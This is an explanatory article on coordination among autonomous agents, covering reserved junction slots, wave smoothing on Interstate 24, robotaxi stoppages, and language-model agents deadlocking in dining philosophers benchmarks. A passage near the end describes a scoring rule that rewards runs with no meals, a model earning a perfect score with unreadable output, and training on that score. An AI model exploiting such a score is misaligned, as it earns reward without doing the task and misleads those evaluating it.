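The manager refuses B's first request because SE is already booked at time 2. B slows down, asks to arrive one step later and gets its booking. The real system also keeps a time margin around each booking. With a margin of one step, B would have to wait until time 4.

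In multi-agent path finding, this is called prioritized planning, with priority set by the order of requests. Each car's path through the junction is fixed, so the manager only has to choose its timing. A planner such as Conflict-Based Search could compare both orders, as it does in the nine-cell crossing, but it would need all the requests at once. Cars arrive continuously, and each needs an answer while it still has room to brake. A junction planner would therefore have to work in short rounds, as RHCR does in a warehouse.

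### What a booking guarantees

Cars that follow the protocol never collide inside the junction, as long as nothing on them breaks. A lost message can delay a car but can't cause a collision, because a car assumes it has no booking until a confirmation arrives. The safety margins cover small errors in timing or position, but not a burst tyre or failed brakes.

The guarantee also depends on cars obeying the intersection manager. The manager cannot cancel a booking, because acknowledging the cancellation would not benefit the car. In Ocado's patented design, by contrast, clearances expire automatically.

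Cars in the junction also ignore most of what their sensors detect. The manager deliberately routes them within a short distance of one another, and a car that braked at every near miss would ruin the schedule. Dresner and Stone tested what happens when this trust is misplaced. They stopped one simulated car dead in a busy junction and counted the cars that had crashed a minute later, including the first:

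| Manager's response | 3 lanes per direction | 6 lanes per direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Refuses all new requests | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also broadcasts a stop message, 60% of cars receive it | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Also broadcasts a stop message, all cars receive it | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Refusing new requests prevents most of the pile-up, even if no car receives the broadcast. But the manager must first detect the crash, and these runs assume that it does so immediately. In further tests, each second of delay in detection did about as much harm as 20% of the cars not receiving the broadcast.

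From these results, Dresner and Stone estimate that their system would cut collisions at junctions by more than 80%. They use a US report that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error. If only the other 5% remained and each involved 3.23 cars instead of one, the total number of cars involved would fall by 84%. The estimate depends on the assumption that software errors would cause no accidents.

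### Delays compared with traffic lights

Dresner and Stone compared the manager with traffic lights on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds in an early simulator with one lane per direction and no turning. At about one car per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all the lights and queues kept growing. A manager with a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. In the full version, with three lanes per direction and some cars turning, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic.

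The comparison favours the manager in some respects. The lights ran on fixed cycles, no pedestrians crossed, and the simulated cars never skidded. But the gap is so large that better lights would probably not have closed it in this setting.

A finer grid does not always help. With two lanes per direction, a 3 × 3 grid did worse than a 2 × 2 grid because cars driving in opposite directions both needed the middle row, even though their paths never met.

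### Cars that never get a slot

The first version of the system could deadlock. Cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed while waiting for a booking crossed slowly and occupied its cells for longer. The next car then had to slow even more. In heavy traffic, bookings became so long that they overflowed the computer's memory. Letting cars accelerate inside the junction fixed this problem.

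Another failure occurred within a single lane, where the front car could fail to get a slot because cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, had booked the cells it needed. The cars behind couldn't use those bookings with the front car in the way, so they eventually cancelled them, and the process could start again.

To fix this, the manager estimates each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After refusing a car, the manager refuses requests from cars farther back in that lane until a nearer car has a booking. A car stopped at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so no car behind it can book first.

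This rule works within each lane and doesn't help a side road that meets a busy main road. Au, Shahidi and Stone (2011) show in *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* that, under first-come-first-served, a side-road car can wait forever if cars on the main road have always already booked a cell it needs, whereas an ordinary traffic light would give it a turn.

Their batch policy collects requests for a few seconds, then handles them in order of a score, a × (waiting time)^b, highest first. If a = 1 and b = 2, a side-road car that has waited 30 seconds scores 900, and a main-road car that has waited 3 seconds scores 9. The side-road car goes first in its batch, but bookings from earlier batches can still block it, so the policy needs a lock. Once a car's score passes a threshold, the manager grants no more bookings on paths that cross its own until it has a slot. Au and colleagues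 prove that every car then eventually gets a slot, as long as refused cars keep sending requests.

### Gridlock between junctions that work

The road network can jam even if each junction, taken alone, would eventually serve every car. For example, suppose four junctions around a city block are joined by short one-way streets that are all full, and the car at the head of each street needs to enter the next one. Each junction's manager would let that car through as soon as there was room, but no room appears because the cars on each street are blocked by those on the next.

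Au and colleagues model the network as a directed graph in which a car can move only into an empty position, so a full ring of cars cannot rotate as it can in standard path finding. They prove that every car reaches its destination if

- each car keeps to a fixed, finite route;
- each junction eventually gives right of way to a car that keeps asking for a free position;
- ties between cars are fair, so that no car loses forever; and
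- no ring of cars ever forms in which each wants the position of the next.

The batch policy with locking meets the second condition. No single junction can meet the last condition, because the ring runs through several. Cars that can change their routes may break such a ring by turning off, unless every street they might use is also full.

### When traffic lights do better

Reservations can also be less efficient than traffic signals. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives theoretical and realistic examples of this, although earlier studies had found lower delays with reservations in many traffic conditions. Levin (2017) says that experiments on a small network around Lamar and 38th Street revealed the problem.

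One weakness of first-come-first-served is that it ignores queue length. In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles studied auctions in which drivers bid for priority. The auctions did better than first-come-first-served, but much of the gain came from their randomness, which gave longer queues a larger share of the junction.

Serving cars one by one can also interrupt the main flow too often. Suppose a side road with two lanes crosses a main road with six. Ten side-road cars interrupt all six lanes ten times if they cross one at a time, but five times if they cross in pairs. A traffic light groups cars automatically because they collect while the light is red.

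A city can use signals at some junctions and reservations at others. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* examines which mix gives the lowest total travel time, after other studies had found that reservations do harm at peak times.

### Junctions without a manager

Cars can also settle among themselves the order in which they cross. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a peer-to-peer version of the reservation system that keeps many of the original's benefits in low to moderate traffic and needs no equipment at the junction. Cai (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, gives cars a protocol for deciding whether each one may take its intended action or must take a worse one. The protocol is proven to guarantee safety in all traffic, but liveness only in sparse traffic.

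The gridlock example shows the difference. A car can avoid hitting its neighbours by watching them, but it cannot see a ring of cars around the block. *Collision Free Autonomous Ground Traffic* treats safety as a property of the whole system and adds coordination rules to cars that otherwise plan their own motion.

These protocols are written rules. If cars used learned policies instead, two cars that reached a junction at the same time would face the same symmetric choice as the robots in DMM's corridor test.

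### How a few cars can calm a wave

On a motorway, all the cars in a lane travel in the same direction, and the usual problem is stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards. If each driver's speed dipped 5% more than that of the driver ahead, a dip of 2 mph would grow to 23 mph fifty cars back. A car that leaves a larger gap and brakes gently can absorb part of the dip. In an experiment on a 260-metre ring road, one controlled car among 20 others greatly smoothed the traffic.

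Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive such a car. It receives the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It also receives suggested speeds for its own position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre ahead, which a program computes from live traffic data. The automated cars don't communicate with one another. The network outputs an acceleration, and its reward at each step is

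r = −0.06 · E − 0.02 · a² − 0.6 · [gap outside the limits] − 0.005 · (gap / speed).

E is the average fuel use of the car and the 24 cars behind it, and a is the car's own acceleration. The bracket equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts 0.18 from the reward for braking at 3 m/s², but only 0.02 for braking at 1 m/s². The last term, which drops out at very low speeds or gaps, discourages the car from falling far behind the car ahead. Because E includes the cars behind, training rewards the network for reducing other drivers' fuel use, whereas training only on the car's own progress would not.

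Lichtlé and colleagues trained a driving controller on recorded drives from Interstate 24 in Tennessee. In the simulator, the lead car replays a recorded drive, followed by one automated car and 24 simulated human drivers. In tests on other recordings with many stop-and-go waves, automating 4% of the cars saved more than 15% of fuel. The automated cars left larger gaps, which reduced throughput, a quantity the reward does not measure directly. When simulated drivers could change lanes, they filled some of the gaps, which recovered throughput but made the controller less effective at smoothing traffic.

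A fixed rule overrides the network if a collision looks possible within six seconds. The rule uses a speed slightly above the car's actual speed, so a car travelling at 30 m/s behind another at the same speed brakes whenever the gap is 30 metres or less. Lichtlé and colleagues chose these numbers by judgment, and the rule does not guarantee safety. If the car in front made an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it would need about 56 metres to stop. The automated car, whose braking the simulation limits to 3 m/s², would need 150 metres and would hit it. A real car needs stronger emergency braking as a backup to the learned controller.

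### The 2022 test on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested wave smoothing in morning traffic near Nashville with 100 cars, nearly all of them Nissan Rogues. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest field test of its kind as of 2023.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that combined central planning with local control. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a controller in each car then determined how the car drove. The planner's commercial traffic data was about three minutes old, and in that time a car at 40 mph covers two miles. The planner therefore combined this data with reports that the test cars sent every second.

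The learned controller on the Nissans and Cadillacs received less information than the one in the simulations. It received the car's speed, the target speed, the current cruise-control settings, and whether there was a car within roughly 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that car. It could control the car only by changing the speed and following-gap settings of the adaptive cruise control, through a circuit that imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

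The speed it requested was also limited to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. At an average of 40 mph, a request for 60 became 45, and a request for 10 became 25. The factory cruise control still kept the distance to the car in front, and a human driver sat at the wheel. These limits work somewhat like a collision shield, but they restrict only the settings, while the cruise control and the driver had to prevent collisions.

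*Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports 22,752 miles driven in 1,022 hours. Because the cars drove in a loop and the drivers switched control on and off, at most 58 cars were controlling inbound traffic at once. On the Friday, the test cars made up 2.0% to 2.7% of traffic across all four lanes, or 2.7% to 3.6% in the three lanes they used, compared with 4% or more in the simulations.

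A new system of 276 roadside cameras recorded the traffic along about four miles of the road and had to assemble each car's full path from at least ten fragments. Cameras cannot measure fuel use, so any estimate of fuel savings in the surrounding traffic depends on a model that calculates fuel use from speed, acceleration and gradient. It is also hard to know how traffic would have moved on the same morning without the test cars. The team changed software during the week, so the five days were not repeats of one experiment.

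Nice and colleagues evaluate only whether the fleet worked as a platform, not whether its algorithms improved traffic. They argue that nobody can model well enough how other drivers respond, which is a reason both to run such tests and to doubt the savings found in simulations. brainai-pro's later *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley researchers, estimates energy savings of 15% to 20%. That is close to the simulated figure, but it applies only to traffic near the controlled cars, not to the whole motorway.

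A later paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), describes a learned system that sets the speed limits for all drivers on the same interstate, and uses the cameras to study how they respond. The system needs no special cars, but it depends on drivers following the signs. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) addresses the transfer of policies from simulation to real cars. Its wave-smoothing task puts one car with a learned policy third in a line of human-driven cars and varies properties such as that car's mass, engine response and tyre grip, which would stay fixed if the policy were trained on a single simulated car.

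### Sharing the road with human drivers

A human driver cannot send a booking request or follow a speed profile to a fraction of a second, so under the basic reservation system the light would stay red for human drivers forever. Dresner and Stone therefore combine bookings with ordinary lights. When a lane has a green light, the manager blocks every cell that a car from that lane could use, even if the lane is empty. Automated cars facing a red light can still book the remaining cells.

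If at most about one driver in ten is human, the manager can give green to one lane at a time and leave most of the junction open for bookings. This keeps the average delay low, but in light traffic human drivers wait longer than they would at a normal light. With more human drivers, the manager has to give green to a whole direction at once. Automated cars still gain a little, but Dresner and Stone acknowledge that the system offers little advantage over traffic lights when many drivers are human. The large reductions in delay therefore come only when nearly all cars are automated.

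Unlike slot reservation, wave smoothing has some effect with only a few automated cars, and the other drivers need no new equipment. It also depends much less on how they drive. If a driver cuts into the gap in front of a car with a learned controller, the benefit shrinks and the cruise control adjusts the distance. At a reserved junction, a driver who runs a red light may meet automated cars whose software ignores near misses until the junction manager detects the problem and warns them.

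## Robotaxi fleets on city streets

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry passengers for a fare. They share ordinary junctions with human drivers and do not book slots to cross. The leading US operator is Waymo, which is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that its fleet had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and provided over 400,000 rides a week. By the company's own figures, these cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. However, dozens of them have stopped and blocked traffic on more than one occasion.

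### Who decides what

Each car decides its own moves, using software that relies heavily on machine learning. The operator decides centrally which software the cars run, where the service operates and when cars return to a depot. It also runs a remote assistance team that answers queries sent by the cars.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. A car that meets an unusual situation asks a human agent for information and advice, but the car stays in control. It keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and sometimes the situation resolves itself.

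Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often its agents step in. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo casts doubt on that claim.

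### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car first asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave this sequence in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission:

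| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark traffic lights, with no notable problems for the cars |
| about 15:00 | Some cars start returning to the depot because Waymo's own buildings have lost power |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and starts parking or recalling its cars |
| next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

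Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop a car could not end without outside help. The filing counts stops, not cars, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders had to move a car twice.

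Some of these stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark lights, but the filing does not give their number. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the software could usually handle them. Waymo had introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution in its early deployment and had not adapted them to a larger fleet.

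The main failure was queueing at a central service, not deadlock, because the cars were waiting for the same small group of people. A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose 800 cars are in the dark area, all 70 agents are free to help them, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. The result depends on how long a car drives before it has to ask again (these times, like the 30 seconds, are invented):

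| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 47 | 0.5 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 240 | 1.7 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 520 | 3.7 minutes |

When cars send requests after four minutes instead of eight, five times as many are stopped. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, but the car also blocks the traffic behind it.

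Some cars may also have been in a true deadlock. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo's figures do not show how often such jams occurred.

The company's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

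Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told city supervisors that cars in such a region no longer need to send a request at each dark light. A single central message can therefore replace thousands of separate requests. This should shorten the queue in another power cut, but it does not help when many cars need advice for other reasons. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

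### When the connection fails

In the power cut, the cars could reach the central service, but it had too few people to answer them. A fleet can also lose contact with the service altogether. Over about 90 minutes on 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo in San Francisco, stopped after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages reported by WIRED. More staff would not have helped, because the fault was in a connection that all the cars shared.

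In Ocado's patented warehouse design, the controller can send other robots around one that has lost contact. On a city street, most of the vehicles behind a stopped robotaxi have human drivers, who have to find their own way around it.

### The Fourth of July gridlock

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. In a letter to the state government, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymos were struggling with traffic and pedestrians before the show began. By the end, they stood in traffic lanes, blocked key streets and trapped shuttle buses. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), which quotes the letter, adds that more than 30 Waymos were stuck for hours in the only parking area for the show.

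Dozens of Waymos were stranded, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that witnesses saw some of them stand still for as long as 20 minutes and that the jam took several hours to clear.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but did not say how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Human drivers were stuck too. Uber, a competitor, told the city that at 9 pm, 66% of its drivers in the park beside the bridge were moving at 10 mph or less. The bridge was also closed to traffic, and more visitors had come than expected.

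The public evidence does not settle what kind of failure this was. At least three explanations are possible, and they may have combined:

- Congestion and dead batteries. An ordinary jam held the cars until their charge ran out, and the dead cars then made the jam worse. Rescue crews had trouble getting in, so there may even have been a kind of deadlock, with the cars waiting for the crews and the crews waiting for the road to clear.
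- Lost contact. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help.
- Queueing. Koopman also noted that a few dozen remote assistants cannot help 100 cars at the same time.

If many batteries ran out around the same time, that would suggest a fault shared by the fleet, such as a poor rule for when to send cars to charge. This is only a guess without the number of dead cars or their charge levels.

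Waymo promised to learn from the event but announced no specific remedy. In his letter, Lurie cited reports that the manual controls meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he asked for working controls and proof that fleets can handle large incidents.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

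Smaller incidents look more like the deadlock in the corridor. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, a robotaxi made by Tesla. A second Waymo had come up behind the Cybercab, which then could not move forwards or backwards. This account comes from the Cybercab's passenger, quoted by Alvarez (2026) in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. Alvarez does not say how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

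If the Waymo in front was also waiting for the Cybercab to move, the cars were deadlocked. If that Waymo could have reversed but was waiting for an agent's advice, the cause was a slow central service. The three cars belonged to two companies, so neither company's staff could direct them all.

Two other cases are even harder to classify:

- In a video posted in May 2026, two Waymos stand at a traffic light through ten green phases. The driver behind them was stuck for 50 minutes and called the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. The cars could have been waiting for each other or for remote assistance, or the same software fault could have stopped both.
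- Three Waymos blocked a residential street in San Francisco. Wang reports that two of them appeared to have touched and that the third seemed to have stopped when it detected them. If so, this began as a minor collision, after which all three cars stopped as a precaution.

None of these was a livelock, because the cars did not keep moving. The closest case is one Trock mentions in passing, a report of Waymos driving in circles in Atlanta. That would be a livelock only if the cars were trying to get somewhere else.

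### Crash rates and stoppages

According to Waymo, its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in San Francisco than human drivers do. Alvarez, also citing Waymo's data, reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes across the fleet over 271 million miles. These comparisons depend on how Waymo matches its driving to that of humans, but the differences are large.

There is no comparable public figure for stoppages. Operators report stops of two minutes or more to the California regulator every quarter, but Waymo claims confidentiality for this data. It voluntarily released the figures for the power cut, which come to about 1.9 stops per car in eleven hours. Without data from a normal day, outsiders cannot tell how unusual that was.

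An average rate would also hide the main problem, which is many cars stopping at once in the same area. Sixty stops are a nuisance when spread across a city over a month, but they can block a district if they all happen there at the same time. Stops tend to cluster because the cars share software, remote staff and communication networks.

Stopped robotaxis can also endanger people without appearing in the crash figures. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, not Waymo's remote staff, moved the car.

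### New rules for emergencies

A California law passed in 2024 required operators to have, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added further rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California DMV, 2026). These let emergency officials electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that don't comply may lose their permits.

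Such an order gives public officials some central control over cars that otherwise drive themselves. It could keep robotaxis away from a fire, but it cannot move a car that is disconnected, out of charge or blocked. After the Fourth of July, KQED reported that Congressman Kevin Mullin was proposing a federal law on how autonomous vehicles handle power cuts and other unusual conditions.

### The freeway ban and the November recalls

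Regulators acted more forcefully when cars kept moving where they should not have. Waymo had recalled thousands of cars earlier in 2026 because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, with at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes, according to a federal recall notice. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

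That month, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a police car slowing the traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the department calling the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

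The next day, the company filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's cars, and that cars had failed to stay stopped at these junctions when police signalled them to. Both recalls are software updates, so the cars can stay in service on other roads.

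This is the clearest case of a fault shared by identical cars. A weakness in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones is little evidence that the next driver will do the same. Because the cars share software, Waymo can also repair the whole fleet with one update, if the update works. The 6 November update did not prevent further incidents.

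During the December 2025 power cut, cars blocked junctions because they waited for permission. The recall for hand signals concerns later cases of the opposite error, in which cars moved when they should have waited. No report links the recall to the changes Waymo made after the power cut. Still, an operator cannot prevent stoppages simply by making its cars less hesitant, because at some junctions they are right to hesitate.

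Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. In late November, it was still developing the remedy.

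## AI agents competing for shared resources

In the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of robotaxis depended on a few dozen remote staff. AI agents can similarly delay one another when they share files, servers or a paid service. Here, an AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to edit a file or restart a program. Most of the models in the experiments below had no special training for the task and worked only from written instructions.

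### The dining philosophers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised a puzzle to illustrate a kind of deadlock. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, no fork remains, and each waits for a neighbour to put one down. The forks stand for anything that only one agent can use at a time.

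There are two classical cures:

- Take forks in a fixed order. Number the forks 1 to 5, and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher who holds one fork then only ever waits for a higher-numbered one. In a circle of waiting philosophers the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round, which is impossible.
- Break the symmetry. If one philosopher starts with the right fork and the others start with the left, the circle cannot close.

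Neither fix guarantees that every philosopher eats, because one seated between two quick neighbours may never find both forks free. LMU's *Dining Philosophers*, a university teaching page, lists this problem, called starvation, alongside deadlock and livelock as failures that a good solution must avoid.

### How language models play

In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of the same language model fill every seat at the table. A run lasts up to 30 time steps. In each step, a model sees the state of its own two forks and chooses to take the left one, take the right one, put down what it holds, or wait. If two neighbours reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it. In the main version, all five choose at once without seeing one another's choices, while in the other version they act one after another.

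| Player | Runs | Deadlock, all at once | 95% interval | Deadlock, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |

The models did this badly despite explicit instructions to avoid deadlock. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, like the robots with identical policies that met in a corridor. Random play has an advantage here because it breaks this symmetry by accident. But random players also waste moves, and as a group they ate 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.44 to 0.46 for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok.

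GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs and random play in 4 of 30. These samples are too small to show which of the two is better, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is too large to be due to chance.

"Deadlock" also has a broad meaning in these figures. A run counts as deadlocked once the philosophers have taken every fork and nobody holds two, even though one of them could still put a fork down. A run also counts if time expires before everyone has eaten a target number of meals. This second rule explains Claude's odd result when the philosophers take turns. In its failed runs, the philosophers mostly waited (about 36% of all actions) or reached for unavailable forks until time ran out.

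### What changed Gemini's rate

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions around it. Except in the last row, five philosophers acted at once:

| Condition | Runs | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Instructions without a goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
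| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Told to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Told to wait now and then before taking a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

With a single round, each philosopher reads the others' plans before acting and can still change its own move. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that one round is too short for the group to agree on who takes a fork and who waits. More rounds let the philosophers respond to one another's changes of plan, much as repeated exchanges of intentions helped the DMM robots in their corridor. The philosophers did what they had announced about 76% of the time. Three rounds required four to five times as many model calls.

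The fixed order was free and produced the most meals of any condition with five philosophers. It was an odd/even rule, under which even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so it resembles the second classical cure more than the first. It also shared the meals badly. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. The odd/even rule makes some neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the lower-numbered one always wins, which probably explains the imbalance. (The runs without a goal scored a perfect 1, because nobody ate anything.)

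The improvement with ten philosophers does not mean that larger fleets jam less. A deadlock requires every philosopher to be holding one fork and waiting for another, which is less likely when there are more philosophers. If each independently starts with the left fork 90% of the time, all five do so in 59% of cases, but all ten in only 35%. Each added philosopher also comes with another fork, whereas adding robots to a warehouse does not add floor space.

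A rate of 0 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so none of these changes is a guarantee. A written rule also works only if every agent follows it. A program that hands out the forks could enforce the same order, and the classical proof would then apply whatever the models did.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that coordination depends on the protocol rather than the model's capability, but their results support only part of this. New instructions cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 0%, but Gemini deadlocked far more often than GPT-5.2 under identical rules, so the model matters too. They also tested the extra rounds and the new instructions only on Gemini.

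### Newer models and a misleading score

All five of these models are now several generations old. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested somewhat newer ones under different rules. The philosophers take turns in a random order, and a run lasts only five rounds. Eating is a separate action, so a meal takes at least three turns and nobody can eat twice. The table covers 30 runs per model with five philosophers:

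| Model | Deadlock | Meals per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 | 0.827 |

These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, but they show that taking turns does not prevent deadlock by itself and that newer models still deadlock in a puzzle with a textbook solution.

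Mistral's philosophers never ate, yet they scored almost as well as Claude's. The score is

The score is a weighted sum that rewards avoiding deadlock (weight 1.0) and meals per philosopher per round (0.5), and penalizes the variance of meals (0.3) and the share of idle actions (0.1).

A run earns a full point for avoiding deadlock, even if nobody eats. The penalty for unequal meals can also make a run with some meals score lower than a run with none. If one philosopher out of five eats once, the group gains 0.02 for the meal but loses 0.048 because the others did not eat. When idle actions are equal, a run scores higher than one without meals only if at least four of the five philosophers eat. Another model scored a perfect 1.0 even though the test program could not read its answers as valid actions.

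This is the language-model version of a controller that only issues "wait" commands. It matters most when developers train on such a score. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B this way, and the trained version deadlocked slightly more often (90% versus 87%) and ate less. They did only one training run, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

### Overloading a shared service

Agents can also cause one another to fail without a deadlock. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The service could have handled all 11 one after another, and Agyemang and colleagues believe that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

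The proposed remedy is a program between the agents and the provider. It limits the number of simultaneous requests, slows down when errors appear, and repeats failed requests so that these failures only delay the agent. In simulations with ten or more agents, it cut the share of agents that failed from 72–100% to 0–18%. Repeating requests was the most important part, since a limit on simultaneous requests alone still left 82% of agents failing in one test. The simulated service was probably harsher than a real one, since 73% of agents failed in the simulation with 11 uncoordinated agents, compared with 27% in the real incident.

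### Two correct agents and a wrong result

An agent can tell whether a fork is free, but it may not notice that another agent has changed the information it is acting on. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a case of this on a live server cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines.

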